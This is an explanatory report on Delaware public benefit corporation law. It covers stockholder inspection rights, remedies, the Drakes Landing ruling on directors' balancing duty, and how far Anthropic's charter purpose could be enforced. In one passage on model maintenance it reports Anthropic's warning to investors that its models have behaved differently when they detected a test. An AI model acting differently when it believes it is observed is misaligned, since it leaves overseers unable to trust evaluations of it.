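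A stockholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing needs only a "credible basis" to find it probable, not proof, under the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Security First Corporation v. U.S. Die Casting and Development Company* (FindLaw). Disagreement with a board's decision is not enough, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) explains. A Birch stockholder who thinks six months of extra safety work was worth $2 billion merely disagrees with the board, but one with evidence that the board never discussed safety has a much better case for inspection.

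A stockholder below the section 367 threshold may also have trouble inspecting the company's documents. In *AmerisourceBergen* (2020), the Delaware Supreme Court generally allowed stockholders to investigate wrongdoing without showing that they could win a lawsuit over it. But it left room to refuse an inspection if the stockholder's only aim was to sue and a procedural bar, such as a lack of standing, would defeat the suit. The holder of 100 shares should therefore have another use for the documents, such as persuading other stockholders to vote against a director or to join a group that meets the threshold.

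Delaware narrowed stockholders' right to inspect a company's books and records in 2025. Previously the law did not define "books and records", and courts sometimes ordered companies to hand over much more than formal documents. Goodwin cites a 2019 case against the software company Palantir in which the Delaware Supreme Court allowed access to directors' and officers' emails and text messages. According to *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025), some orders came close to full discovery, the exchange of evidence that normally happens after a lawsuit begins. The legislature responded on March 25, 2025, with changes that apply to demands made after February 17.

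The Delaware Code now has a closed list of nine types of document that a stockholder can ask to inspect. It includes the charter and bylaws, minutes of board and committee meetings, materials the board received in connection with its actions, communications to stockholders generally, annual financial statements, and directors' independence questionnaires. The stockholder must describe the documents with reasonable particularity, and the documents must be specifically related to the stockholder's purpose. The company can redact unrelated passages. It can also require that any later complaint be treated as including all the documents it produced, which makes it harder for a stockholder to quote one damaging line out of context.

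At Birch, the fund could obtain the testers' report, because the board had read it before deciding. It probably could not obtain an email in which an engineer told his manager that the monitoring would not work, unless someone had passed it to the board. To get other specific records, a stockholder must show a compelling need and present clear and convincing evidence that the records are necessary. The fund would struggle to meet that standard without already knowing what was in the email.

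A company is much better protected if it keeps good minutes and responds properly to a stockholder's request for records. If it has no board minutes, a court can order it to produce their functional equivalent, which might include emails. In one case under the new law, published by the Delaware Courts, a company failed to take part in the proceedings in good faith, and the judge awarded the stockholder nearly all the records he wanted, including substitutes for missing ones.

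Directors have broader access than stockholders. A director can examine the listed records and "other corporate records" for any purpose reasonably related to his or her position. A dissenting director at Birch could therefore probably read the engineer's email, but could not sue over it without enough stock.

The 2025 changes do not limit discovery once a lawsuit is under way. But a plaintiff normally gets discovery only after the suit survives a motion to dismiss, and to survive, it needs the specific facts that discovery might have revealed.

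### The statement to stockholders

Section 366 requires a PBC to send its stockholders a statement at least every two years, without their having to demand it, about how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it materially affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success.

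Unlike a benefit corporation under the model law, the company does not have to publish its report unless its charter or bylaws require it. The difference is smaller at a listed company, where any of the many stockholders can pass the report to a journalist unless the company has restricted its use. But customers and other outsiders have no right to it.

The board also chooses the objectives and the standards, and no independent auditor has to check the results. Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* said Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. A lab could report how many free accounts it gave to schools and omit how often its models gave dangerous answers. Stockholders could object that this did not measure the stated benefit, but the statute does not provide an alternative standard.

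Still, the statement can help a plaintiff. Suppose Birch's board had set a goal of releasing no model that gave dangerous instructions in more than 1 in 1,000 test conversations, and then released one that did so in 1 in 200. Missing the target would not by itself be a breach, because the board may weigh safety against profit. But the fund could ask for the minutes in which the board discussed the target, and if there were none, it would have evidence that the decision was uninformed.

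A suit to make a company send the statement is probably not a suit "to enforce the balancing requirement", so under section 367's wording a holder of one share could bring it. Judges are also more comfortable ordering a company to send an overdue document than telling it how much weight to give safety. Directors who knowingly mislead stockholders in the statement may breach their fiduciary duties, and federal securities law may also apply.

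### What a court could order

The PBC sections of the code list no remedies for a failure to balance. The Court of Chancery can use its ordinary powers, which include ordering people to do things and awarding money.

An injunction would be the most useful remedy if a stockholder could get one in time. To stop a decision before trial, the plaintiff must usually show that it is likely to win, that it will otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair, and that an injunction would do more good than harm. The Birch fund would have trouble with all three, because it would probably lose under the safe harbor, its stock had risen in value, and the delay would cost the company $2 billion. It would also have to act before the release, which it might not know about in advance.

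A court could instead order the board to decide again with better information. This is a more realistic request when directors approved a release without reading any safety reports, because the judge would not have to choose between safety and profit. But the board could then read the reports and make the same decision, and the safe harbor would probably protect it.

A declaration is a formal ruling about the parties' legal rights, for example that Birch's directors breached their duty. It would not by itself stop the release or make anyone pay. But stockholders could cite it when they voted on directors. Other boards could also use it to understand the balancing requirement, which matters because there are few court decisions in this area.

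Courts can also undo a transaction, a remedy called rescission. In the earlier example, the pet food company bought cheaper food from its new parent at 20% above wholesale. A judge could cancel that supply contract and order the parent to return the excess payments. Rescission becomes much harder after two companies have merged or a third party has relied on the deal in good faith. It could not reverse a lab's release of a model for anyone to download, because no order could retrieve every copy.

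Damages remain available where exculpation does not apply, mainly when directors had a conflict of interest. Exculpation is also narrower for officers than for directors, because Section 102(b)(7) does not let a charter excuse officers from damages in a derivative suit. If Birch's chief executive carelessly failed to give the board the testers' report, the fund might have a claim against her as an officer, even if she was also a director. The fund would still have to deal with the demand requirement and show that Birch had lost money.

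Even a successful derivative suit would bring the plaintiff very little money. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, if Anthropic's directors had to pay the company $100 million, a stockholder with a $2 million stake would gain about $133. Lawyers usually bring these cases hoping the court will award them fees based on the benefit to the company. A court would find it harder to value a more careful safety review than a $100 million payment.

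## How often has the duty been tested in court, and what happened?

The Delaware Court of Chancery has issued one written decision on the balancing requirement, in a suit by stockholders who were complaining about price. Vice Chancellor Cook dismissed the suit, *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, on July 29, 2026, nearly 13 years after companies could first become PBCs. The lawyers who analyzed the ruling that summer named no case in which a court had decided whether directors neglected their company's public purpose.

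### MPower's emergency financing

Cook took the facts from the stockholders' complaint, so they are one side's account.

MPower Financing is a private Delaware PBC that lends money to international students to attend college in the United States. It raises the money from banks and other lenders and has made more than $600 million in loans. Its agreements with those lenders required it to have at least $17 million in cash on January 31, 2025. In October 2024, it hired an investment bank to raise up to $100 million by selling shares at more than $20 each, but the effort failed.

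Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, offered MPower $15 million on January 20. MPower already owed them nearly $109 million. Together they also owned 25.5% of its common stock, and Tilden Park had chosen two of its directors. On January 30, the day before the deadline, the funds raised their offer to $20 million and added a right to exchange the existing debt for new shares at $2.04 each. The final price was $2.25, compared with $15.50 in MPower's previous funding round, in July 2021.

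The price determined how many shares the funds would get. At $15.50, $109 million would buy about 7 million shares, but at $2.25 it would buy about 48 million. The exchange would raise the funds' stake from about 25% to nearly 85% and cut everyone else's from 74.5% to 15%. The plaintiffs' combined stake would fall from nearly 30% to about 6%.

The board approved the offer on January 31 but kept the right to look for a better one, and Tilden Park's two directors did not vote. In February the board appointed a special committee of three directors who had no stake in the deal. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, Gordian Capital. It told Gordian to look for the same amount of money on terms that would reduce the other stockholders' ownership by much less. Other investors had from March 6 to March 15 to study MPower's records and make an offer. Gordian turned down a group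 of existing stockholders that proposed to raise $20 million.

MPower's chief executive and one of the company's lawyers recommended a stockholder vote on the deal, and in mid-March two groups that together owned more than half of the stock wrote to the board to ask for one. One of Tilden Park's directors objected, and the vote never took place. The committee approved the deal on March 28. The funds agreed to lend about $28.1 million and received the right to appoint seven directors and to veto new shares, new debt, mergers and changes to the company's governing documents.

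### How the claim failed

Eleven current and former stockholders sued in August 2025, claiming that the committee had breached its fiduciary duties and that the two funds had helped it do so. They also asked for an injunction, but the court refused to speed up the case. They dropped the injunction request at a hearing in April 2026, more than a year after the deal.

Cook first had to decide whether *Revlon* applied. Delaware judges have used the name for both directors' duty to get the best price when they sell control of a company and enhanced scrutiny, in which a judge asks whether the directors acted reasonably in such a sale. Cook found earlier decisions "less than clear" about which of the two *Revlon* imposes, so he considered each.

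He held that PBC directors do not have the *Revlon* duty, because they must balance three interests and cannot do so if they have to put price first. Even the plaintiffs had accepted that the court might need to modify *Revlon* for a PBC.

Cook did not decide whether enhanced scrutiny applied, because the safe harbor was enough to end the case. Judges normally defer to a board's decision unless the directors had a conflict of interest or were grossly negligent. They apply enhanced scrutiny to a sale of control because greed and other personal motives can influence even well-meaning directors and their advisers. Cook observed that this risk remains at a PBC. He suggested that a court might ask whether the directors' balancing of the three interests fell outside a range of reasonableness, a test he called "PBC enhanced scrutiny".

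The plaintiffs conceded that the three directors had no conflict of interest. To get past the safe harbor, they therefore had to allege facts suggesting that the committee was uninformed or that no sensible person would have approved the deal.

Cook left open how strict the test for an informed decision is when control changes hands. Under the more lenient version, directors count as informed unless they were grossly negligent, which in Delaware company law means close to reckless. The plaintiffs' lawyer told Cook that they had no facts to show gross negligence. Under enhanced scrutiny, the plaintiffs would have to show that the directors' efforts to inform themselves were unreasonable, and Cook held that at a PBC this test covers all three interests. The plaintiffs had complained only that Gordian should have looked harder for a better deal, for example by approaching the student lenders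 Sallie Mae and SoFi. That complaint concerned stockholders' money, and they had not alleged that the committee knew too little about the students or anyone else the deal would affect.

This part of the opinion could also hurt a stockholder who does care about the purpose. In *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026), the law firm Sidley takes Cook to mean that a plaintiff must show that directors failed to inform themselves "as to all three" interests. Read literally, that rule would treat a board as informed if it studied the price carefully but never discussed the purpose. Cook probably did not intend this, since his reason for the rule was that PBC directors have more to consider than other directors. The rule may also apply only when control of a company changes hands, because he derived it from enhanced scrutiny. A court would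 probably use the gross negligence test for a decision like the early release of a risky model by Birch, the imaginary AI lab.

Cook interpreted the last condition of the safe harbor as a test for waste, which requires that the company received essentially nothing for what it gave up. MPower had received cash that it urgently needed, so the plaintiffs could not meet that test, and they had not tried to. This interpretation leaves very little room for claims about a neglected purpose, because waste depends on what the company received, regardless of what the public lost. Birch made $2 billion by releasing its model early, so a court would be very unlikely to call the release waste, even if the model harmed many people.

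In a later brief, the plaintiffs argued that the committee had done no balancing. Cook rejected this because plaintiffs cannot add to their complaint in a brief, and because these plaintiffs had no specific facts to support the argument. They said nothing in the record showed any balancing, but they had never used their section 220 right to ask for MPower's documents. The committee's minutes might have shown whether the three directors ever discussed the students.

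The claim against the two funds failed along with the claim against the directors, because no one can be liable for helping with a breach that did not happen. Glover and Korn (2026), of the law firm Gibson Dunn, point out in *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* that a plaintiff could still sue a buyer or a controlling stockholder over its own conduct. Cook did not consider whether the funds controlled MPower and therefore themselves owed duties to the other stockholders. They think a complaint based on that theory could be much harder to dismiss.

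To enforce MPower's purpose, the plaintiffs could have alleged that the committee never asked whether two investment funds would keep lending to international students, or that it ignored that 85% of the stock would give the funds enough votes to remove the purpose from the charter. The committee might have answered that MPower could not have lent to anyone if it had run out of cash. The plaintiffs made neither allegation. MPower's status as a PBC affected the case mainly by protecting the directors from a claim about price.

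### What the ruling settled

Cook made some points that were not necessary to his result. Glover and Korn describe several of the points that most favor directors as "express dicta", remarks that do not bind later judges.

| Question | Cook's answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Must PBC directors seek only the best price when control changes hands? | No | Decided |
| Who has to address the safe harbor first? | The plaintiffs, who must allege facts suggesting that it does not apply | Decided |
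| When does a decision fail the safe harbor's last condition? | When it amounts to waste | Decided |
| Can outsiders be liable for helping directors whom the safe harbor protects? | No, because there was no breach to help with | Decided |
| Does PBC enhanced scrutiny apply to a change of control? | Possibly, but these plaintiffs would almost certainly have lost anyway | Left open |
| Can directors be uninformed without being grossly negligent? | Perhaps, when control changes hands | Left open |
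| Would MPower's exculpation clause and Delaware's general safe harbor for conflicted deals also have ended the case? | Almost certainly | Remark |
| Can a complete failure to balance be bad faith? | Conceivably, though section 365(c) limits the consequences | Remark |

Even the first answer may be open to challenge. Law firms treat it as the main holding, including Morris Nichols, which represented Tilden Park. The firm's *Chancery Dismisses Stockholder Challenge to PBC Change-of-Control Financing* (2026) states that *Revlon* "imposes no best-price standard of conduct on PBC directors". But Cook dismissed the case under the safe harbor, so a later judge could argue that Cook did not have to decide what *Revlon* requires. That argument would probably fail, because the text of section 365(a) strongly supports Cook's answer.

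Most commentary on the case comes from law firms, some of which have an interest in how people understand it. Dechert (2026), which represented Tilden Park, presents the ruling as an important win for its client. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, conclude that a PBC board that is informed, disinterested and rational should have "significant protection and flexibility". They are lawyers at Wilson Sonsini, which was Anthropic's counsel for its stock market listing. Their conclusion matches what Cook wrote, and firms with no known connection to the case or to Anthropic reached similar conclusions.

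Glover and Korn are the most cautious. They stress that Cook ruled on a complaint with "significant concessions", before either side had gathered evidence, and they warned in early August that the Delaware Supreme Court might review the decision. The losing side normally has 30 days to appeal, which would have run out at the end of August, and Sidley's September note mentions no appeal. Without a Supreme Court ruling, another judge of the Court of Chancery could still disagree with Cook, though Chancery judges usually give one another's decisions a lot of weight.

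### How few cases there are

Law firms describe the earlier case law slightly differently. Simmerman and colleagues write that there was no "direct case law guidance" on PBCs before *Drakes Landing*. Glover and Korn write that there was "almost no case law" on what directors owe stockholders when a PBC is sold, and little on the PBC statute as a whole. Weil calls decisions on the duties of PBC directors and officers "scarce". Morrison Foerster (2026) claims only that *Drakes Landing* is the first Court of Chancery case to deal with the balancing test in a change of control.

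Richards Layton's *Court of Chancery Holds “Revlon Duties” Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* (2026) makes a similar claim but limits it to written decisions. The limit matters because Delaware judges sometimes rule orally, and lawyers can easily overlook a ruling that exists only in a transcript. Cook ruled orally in this case in August 2025, when he refused by telephone to speed it up.

These sources point to one written decision on the balancing requirement and none on a claim that directors neglected the purpose. They would not include suits that settled early or that a judge dismissed without an opinion. They also don't cover every suit against a PBC, since stockholders can sue one over misleading accounts or a director's self-dealing, as they can any other company. Such a suit might not test the balancing requirement, even if it involved a well-known listed PBC.

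The number of companies at risk of such a suit was also small for most of the period. Lemonade listed in 2020 and Warby Parker in 2021. Weil's August 2026 count of nearly two dozen listed PBCs includes companies that were only planning to list. It leaves out private PBCs such as MPower, but few of those have the thousands of outside stockholders that make a lawsuit more likely.

### Whether companies obey a simpler rule

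Court cases show little about whether directors balance the three interests, and outsiders cannot easily observe it. They can more easily check whether a company publishes a report. In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, Murray (2015) used hand-collected data to check this for early benefit corporations, the related form in other states, and found that fewer than 10% had complied with their reporting duty.

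Most of these companies neglected a fairly clear duty. Under the model law, a company must send stockholders its report within 120 days of the end of its financial year and post it on its website if it has one. The report must describe how far the company achieved its public benefit and what got in the way. It must also use an outside standard, which B Lab offered free online.

Murray blamed the weakness of the reporting rules partly on a lack of enforcement. Only a minority of states required companies to file the report with a government office, and only a few set a specific penalty for failing to produce one. Most states may have been relying on stockholders to sue, but the 2014 version of the model law requires stockholders to own at least 2% of the company to do so. Under the model law, the other groups that directors must consider have no right to sue, and directors do not have to pay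 damages for failing to create a public benefit.

Murray's figure comes from the first years of the form, when many of the companies were new, so it may not reflect how large or listed companies behave. It also cannot be applied to Delaware, where companies need not publish their statements, so an outsider who finds none online cannot tell whether the company broke the rule. But Murray's result shows that the absence of a lawsuit is weak evidence of compliance, because most of the companies he studied broke a rule that anyone with internet access could check, despite the risk of being sued.

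### Why stockholders rarely sue

The ownership threshold in section 367 keeps most individual investors from suing, but it does not explain why large investors have not sued. The *Drakes Landing* plaintiffs together owned nearly 15 times the 2% that stockholders of a private company need, and many funds own more than the $2 million of stock needed at a large listed company.

The threshold applies to suits "to enforce the balancing requirement", so a stockholder who wants a higher price can argue that their suit enforces something else and is not covered. If courts accept that argument, a small stockholder could sue over price but not over the purpose. The suit over price would still have to get past the safe harbor.

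Stockholders' lack of a financial reason to sue probably matters more. The MPower plaintiffs had a strong one, because they stood to lose about four-fifths of their stake in the company. Stockholders seldom lose nearly that much when a company neglects its public purpose, and they often gain, as they did at Birch. A stockholder who sues anyway would pay for a case that mostly benefits other people and that the safe harbor makes very hard to win.

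Investors know, or can find out, that a PBC's board may give up some profit for the public benefit, so those who object can invest elsewhere. This could explain why few investors sue boards that favor the purpose. It does not explain the lack of suits against boards that favor profit, since one would expect people who choose to invest in a PBC to care about the purpose more than most investors do. The MPower plaintiffs included Educational Testing Service, the nonprofit behind the TOEFL, an English test that many international students take to get into American universities. It had an obvious interest in MPower's mission, but the complaint it joined was about price and dilution.

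Some disputes may end privately. A stockholder can inspect the company's documents, threaten to sue, and then accept a change of policy or an offer for its shares. Published court opinions would not show such settlements, and their number is unknown. Private pressure does not always work. At MPower, holders of more than half of the stock could not get a vote.

Another possible explanation for the lack of lawsuits is that most directors comply. A well-advised listed company has good reason to keep the kind of record that Wachtell Lipton recommends, since it takes little of the board's time. But this kind of compliance would not show that the purpose affects what companies do.

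Weak incentives and poor odds seem to explain more than the threshold does. *Drakes Landing* could give some investors a stronger incentive to sue over the public benefit. Cook dismissed a complaint that was only about price, so the next investors who lose money in a PBC deal have a reason to ask for the minutes and look for evidence that the board also ignored the public benefit. The first ruling on a neglected purpose may therefore come in a suit by people who mainly want a better price.

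### How the form could have mattered at Twitter

The PBC form can change what a board does even if nobody sues. In April 2022, Elon Musk offered to buy Twitter, an ordinary Delaware corporation, for $54.20 a share, or about $44 billion. The board accepted within two weeks. When Musk tried to back out that July, the company sued to make him complete the purchase, which he did in October.

Twitter's directors had little room to consider what Musk would do with the company. In his 2014 article, which Cook quotes, Strine explained that an ordinary board selling control may not favor the bidder who would be the most responsible steward of the business. "Dollars for stockholders is the only end that may be considered," he wrote. The board could have refused to sell if it believed the company was worth more, but Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, thought Musk's offer was too high for the board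 to do that.

Suppose Twitter had been a PBC whose charter named healthy public debate as its benefit. Its lawyers could have told the directors they were free to consider Musk's plans for content moderation and staff as well as his price. The directors could have taken a lower offer from another buyer, or let Musk walk away in July. A stockholder who sued over the lost money would have had to get past the safe harbor. The directors would have known this when deciding, and Musk, knowing it too, might have offered commitments about how he would run the company. Glover and Korn likewise expect the ruling to matter to bidders who compete on something other than price.

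The PBC statute would not have required the directors to reject Musk's offer of $54.20 a share. They could have accepted it after weighing the same three interests, and the safe harbor would have protected that decision too.

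## What does Anthropic's charter promise, and could breaking the promise be proved?

The version of Anthropic's certificate of incorporation dated May 7, 2026 commits the company to a single public benefit, which CNA quotes: "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". A stockholder who accuses the directors of neglecting this purpose would have to base the case on those 14 words.

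The public benefit purpose in Anthropic's charter rules out very little that a well-advised board would want to do. In 2026, Anthropic loosened its main safety policy and refused to loosen its limits on military use, and its directors could defend both decisions as serving that purpose.

### How the wording has changed

Under Anthropic's first certificate, from 2021, the company was to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Willison (2026), a software developer and AI blogger, quoted this wording from copies that Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices, had obtained from the State of Delaware. Later certificates replaced the quoted phrase with the "long term benefit" wording.

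The change attracted little attention. In its newsletter post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, AI Lab Watch rated only one piece of new information as even moderately important, and it concerned the votes needed to change the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board.

On paper, the current wording is slightly more demanding. Almost any successful AI product counts as a "technological improvement", even if it does damage later, whereas a long-term benefit has to last. But neither version sets a minimum benefit or a way to measure it.

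Anthropic's prospectus uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times in 318 pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. The term does not add a second promise. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that contains the prospectus, restates the charter's purpose in nearly the same words.

Anthropic makes stronger statements outside its charter. Boston 25 News reported that Anthropic says in its regulatory filings that it wants to "help bring humanity safely" into an era of transformative AI. On its website, Anthropic (2026) describes itself as dedicated to securing AI's benefits and "mitigating its risks". The charter's purpose clause contains neither "safely" nor "risks". Section 365(a) requires directors to balance the public benefit identified in the charter, so a stockholder could use the other statements only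 as evidence of what the clause means.

### What each word would rule out

"Responsibly" describes how Anthropic must work. It would rule out releasing a powerful model without testing it, or ignoring a serious danger its own staff had found. A court could read the word as a standard of care, which directors meet by following a sensible process. It could also judge by results, so that a careful release that went badly would count as irresponsible. The first reading is more natural, since a careful driver is still a responsible driver after an accident that was not her fault. On that reading, though, the word adds little to the directors' existing duty to inform themselves.

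A plaintiff would need a benchmark for responsible conduct, and the most obvious one is Anthropic's own behavior. Gadinis (2026) credits the company with publishing the first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The policy tied safety tests to thresholds in model capability, and two rival labs adopted similar frameworks within months. The founders told investors that they had held back their most capable model until they had built satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue". If Anthropic later released a comparable model without safeguards, a stockholder could argue that it had failed to meet its own standard of responsibility. The company could answer that its standard had changed as it learned more.

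"Develop and maintain" describes the business itself and is the easiest part of the clause to test. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to pay about $895 billion, almost all of it for computing. If Anthropic stopped building models and rented those computers to other companies, it would no longer be developing advanced AI, and its accounts would show that.

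"Maintain" could also cover how Anthropic looks after models already in use. According to Gadinis, the company has warned investors that its monitoring does not cover all deployments and that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test. A stockholder could cite these warnings as evidence of poor maintenance. But the warnings also suggest that the directors knew about the problems, which helps the directors show that their decisions were informed.

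The charter says "develop," so a board that permanently stopped building advanced AI because it thought the work was too dangerous would be abandoning the activity the charter names. That is an odd result for a company that tells investors AI could pose existential risks. The word "responsibly" would support a pause, but it is harder to read it as allowing a permanent stop. The directors would probably still win a lawsuit over the decision, because they may also weigh the interests of everyone the company affects.

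"The long term benefit of humanity" would rule out a plan that openly sacrificed most people for a favored group, such as an agreement to help one government dominate all others. It would also rule out knowingly causing lasting damage for a quick profit. Milder cases would be very hard to prove, for three reasons:

- The benefit may take decades to appear, and a judge cannot wait to see whether it does.
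- Humanity is a very large group, so gains for some people can outweigh losses for others. A model that speeds up cancer research and also puts translators out of work might well benefit humanity overall.
- The directors can argue that things would have been worse without them.

The last argument is especially strong at an AI company. If careless rivals will build dangerous systems anyway, it may be better for humanity if a careful company stays ahead of them, which takes revenue, computers and new models. On this view, growth serves the public benefit purpose, and the directors hardly ever have a conflict to balance. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger on AI who went through the filing in detail, reports that Anthropic presents the use of AI to improve AI as central to its business plan and claims that it will lose to its rivals without it. A court would have no good way to decide between a critic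 who called this plan reckless and directors who called it responsible.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic has described the law differently to different readers. On the cover of the registration statement, the company says it is "required to balance" the three interests. On its web page *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it says Delaware law "expressly permits" directors to do so, and that this gives the board "legal latitude". The first description, which a plaintiff would quote, fits the reading of the statute as an obligation, and the second fits the reading of it as protection for directors.

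The risk warnings fit the shield reading better. According to CNA, Anthropic told investors that the safe harbor protects its board, and warned them that the board may not resolve conflicts among the three interests in stockholders' favor. Stockholders who lose money because the company put safety first will therefore find it hard to claim that they weren't warned.

Anthropic also warned investors that it "cannot assure" them it will achieve the Company Purpose. This warning is consistent with the charter, because the statute requires directors to balance the purpose against other interests but does not require them to achieve it. If Anthropic's models turned out to harm humanity, that would not by itself be a breach.

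In a warning about its culture, Anthropic also lists drifting away from its mission as a business risk, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report on the filing. It names competition, the departure of senior people and rapid growth as possible causes. A stockholder who cares about the public benefit purpose could use this to show that the directors knew of the danger.

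What a successful plaintiff could recover also depends on other parts of the certificate, most importantly whether Anthropic has opted out of section 365(c). Opting out would be a notable concession to stockholders, but CNA's account of Anthropic's disclosures mentions only protection for the board.

A certificate can require stockholders to bring lawsuits about the company's internal affairs in particular courts, but Section 115 of Delaware's corporation law prohibits it from excluding Delaware's own courts. A dispute over balancing would therefore most likely come before the Court of Chancery, where Cook decided *Drakes Landing*.

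Section 366 also requires Anthropic to send stockholders a statement every two years on how well it has kept its promise. Anthropic's 2021 certificate named a public benefit, so the company should have sent at least two statements before it listed. CNA describes the reporting duty but doesn't mention any statement from Anthropic. Investors who bought in the November 2026 offering and keep their shares should receive one by November 2028. Its objectives and standards could give a plaintiff something more precise to rely on than the charter.

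### Dropping the pledge to pause

Anthropic pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

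This looks like the kind of decision a purpose clause should affect. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test of Anthropic's commitment would come when the public benefit "becomes costly". Pausing while competitors continue is very costly, and Anthropic removed its promise to do so before it had to act on it.

To challenge the rewrite in a derivative suit, a stockholder would have to plead specific facts showing that:

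- the stockholder already owned Anthropic stock in February 2026, and owns enough now to meet the ownership threshold;
- the board made the change, or knew about it and let it happen;
- the safe harbor does not cover the decision; and
- asking the current board to sue would be futile.

Most of the evidence about what the board knew and did would be in the minutes. The plaintiff's best evidence would be minutes showing that the directors approved the new policy after hearing about competitors and revenue, but without any analysis of its effect on safety. The plaintiff could then argue that the directors had not informed themselves about one of the three interests. An argument that the new policy is worse would be weaker, because it disputes the decision itself rather than how the directors made it.

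If the board did discuss safety, the safe harbor would almost certainly end the case. The directors could say that a pause by one company would leave the most advanced AI to less careful developers, so keeping the pledge might have made humanity worse off. A plaintiff would have to show that no sensible person could accept that argument, though plenty of sensible people disagree with it. Under Cook's reading, the plaintiff would have to show something close to waste, which would be hard because Anthropic gained the very valuable freedom to keep developing its models.

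The plaintiff would also struggle to show a loss. Three months after the rewrite, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. Even if a court ordered the board to reconsider, the directors could adopt the same policy again.

The board may never have voted on the change, since companies often leave policies to their executives. Because section 365 puts the balancing duty on the board, the plaintiff would then have to argue that the directors should have taken up the question themselves. The lack of a vote might help the plaintiff, because the safe harbor protects decisions and may not cover directors who never made one. The default rule in section 365(c) would still usually save the directors from paying damages.

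The rewritten policy could provide better evidence in a future case. In a November 2 amendment to its prospectus, Anthropic said its internal estimates suggest that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, Rijo reports. Meeting that definition may trigger extra safety rules. If Anthropic met it and the board did nothing, a stockholder could point to a written threshold, the date Anthropic crossed it, and the missing safeguards. That would be much easier to prove than a failure to benefit humanity. But Anthropic could change the policy again first, and the new version would become the benchmark.

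### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic prohibits the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Gadinis writes that the company clashed with the federal government to preserve that policy. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*, the Trump administration wanted Anthropic to remove guardrails, and the Pentagon deemed it a supply chain risk when it refused.

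Here the likely plaintiff is a stockholder who cares about money. The stockholder would claim that the refusal damaged Anthropic's business with the government and with companies that supply the government, and would have to identify contracts or customers that Anthropic lost. This stockholder has an advantage over the one who objects to the scaling policy, because a court can measure the company's loss from a lost contract.

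The safe harbor would still defeat the claim if the directors had informed themselves about the cost. They could say that responsible development includes deciding what a model should not be used for, and that a ban on mass surveillance protects many people. They could also defend the refusal on business grounds. Gadinis argues that Anthropic sells "trust and predictability" to clients such as banks, insurers and drugmakers. An ordinary company's board could make that argument too, so the PBC form would matter most if the directors admitted refusing even though it was bad for business.

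If Anthropic had given in, a stockholder suing to enforce the charter's purpose would have argued that no responsible developer lets its models run mass surveillance or choose human targets without supervision. The directors could have answered that national defense protects people, that elected governments should decide how to use weapons, and that the military would otherwise buy a less reliable model from someone else. The stockholder would probably have lost, because the purpose clause does not mention weapons, surveillance or governments, and many sensible people would find at least one of those answers persuasive.

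The charter therefore left Anthropic free to resist the government or to agree, and the same clause would protect its directors either way. Explaining why it resisted would require looking at the people who run the company and the customers and employees it wanted to keep.

A third kind of stockholder might argue that the refusal was a breach, because weakening the US military harms humanity in the long run. This claim would fail for the same reasons, but a stockholder could make it in good faith. People who want Anthropic to be less cautious can therefore also invoke the clause, which is a problem for anyone who hopes it will make the company more cautious.

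### Promises outside the charter

Many of Anthropic's promises are more specific than its charter. Gadinis mentions a pledge to keep Claude, the company's AI model, free of advertising. According to Boston 25 News, Anthropic has also promised 5% or more of its stock to a fund for public benefit, and the founders have promised to give away 80% of what they own. When the shares began trading in November 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei said the company would not bend to business or political pressure.

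| Promise | Who made it | How it could end |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose clause | The company, in its charter | The company amends its charter, which takes a stockholder vote |
| Responsible Scaling Policy | The company | The company rewrites it, as it did in February 2026 |
| Limits on surveillance and weapons | The company | The company changes its policy |
| No advertising in Claude | The company | The company changes its business model |
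| At least 5% of stock for a public benefit fund | The company | The company withholds stock it has not yet transferred, unless a contract binds it |
| 80% of the founders' wealth | The founders, personally | A founder changes his or her mind, unless a contract binds that founder |
| No bending to pressure | The chief executive | He or a successor acts differently |

Outsiders could tell fairly easily whether Anthropic had kept most of these promises. For example, anyone who uses Claude could see whether it showed advertisements. But a stockholder who sued over advertising would have to tie the complaint to the charter by arguing that advertising was inconsistent with responsible AI, and the directors could reply that it paid for free access. Investors who relied on a broken promise when they bought their shares might have a separate claim for misstatement.

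The giving pledges concern what happens to wealth after Anthropic has created it, so whether the founders keep them would not show whether the company develops AI safely. The pledges still involve a lot of money. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 5% of Anthropic's stock is worth $75 billion. The company also matches donations, which led to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo. Without those charges, its operating loss of $567 million would have been a profit of about $1.4 billion.

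Amodei's remark is the least useful in court because it describes an attitude without committing the company to any action. It is also hard to reconcile with the February rewrite. Critics could say Anthropic gave in to business pressure when it dropped the pledge to pause, though supporters could cite the Pentagon dispute as evidence that it does not give in to political pressure.

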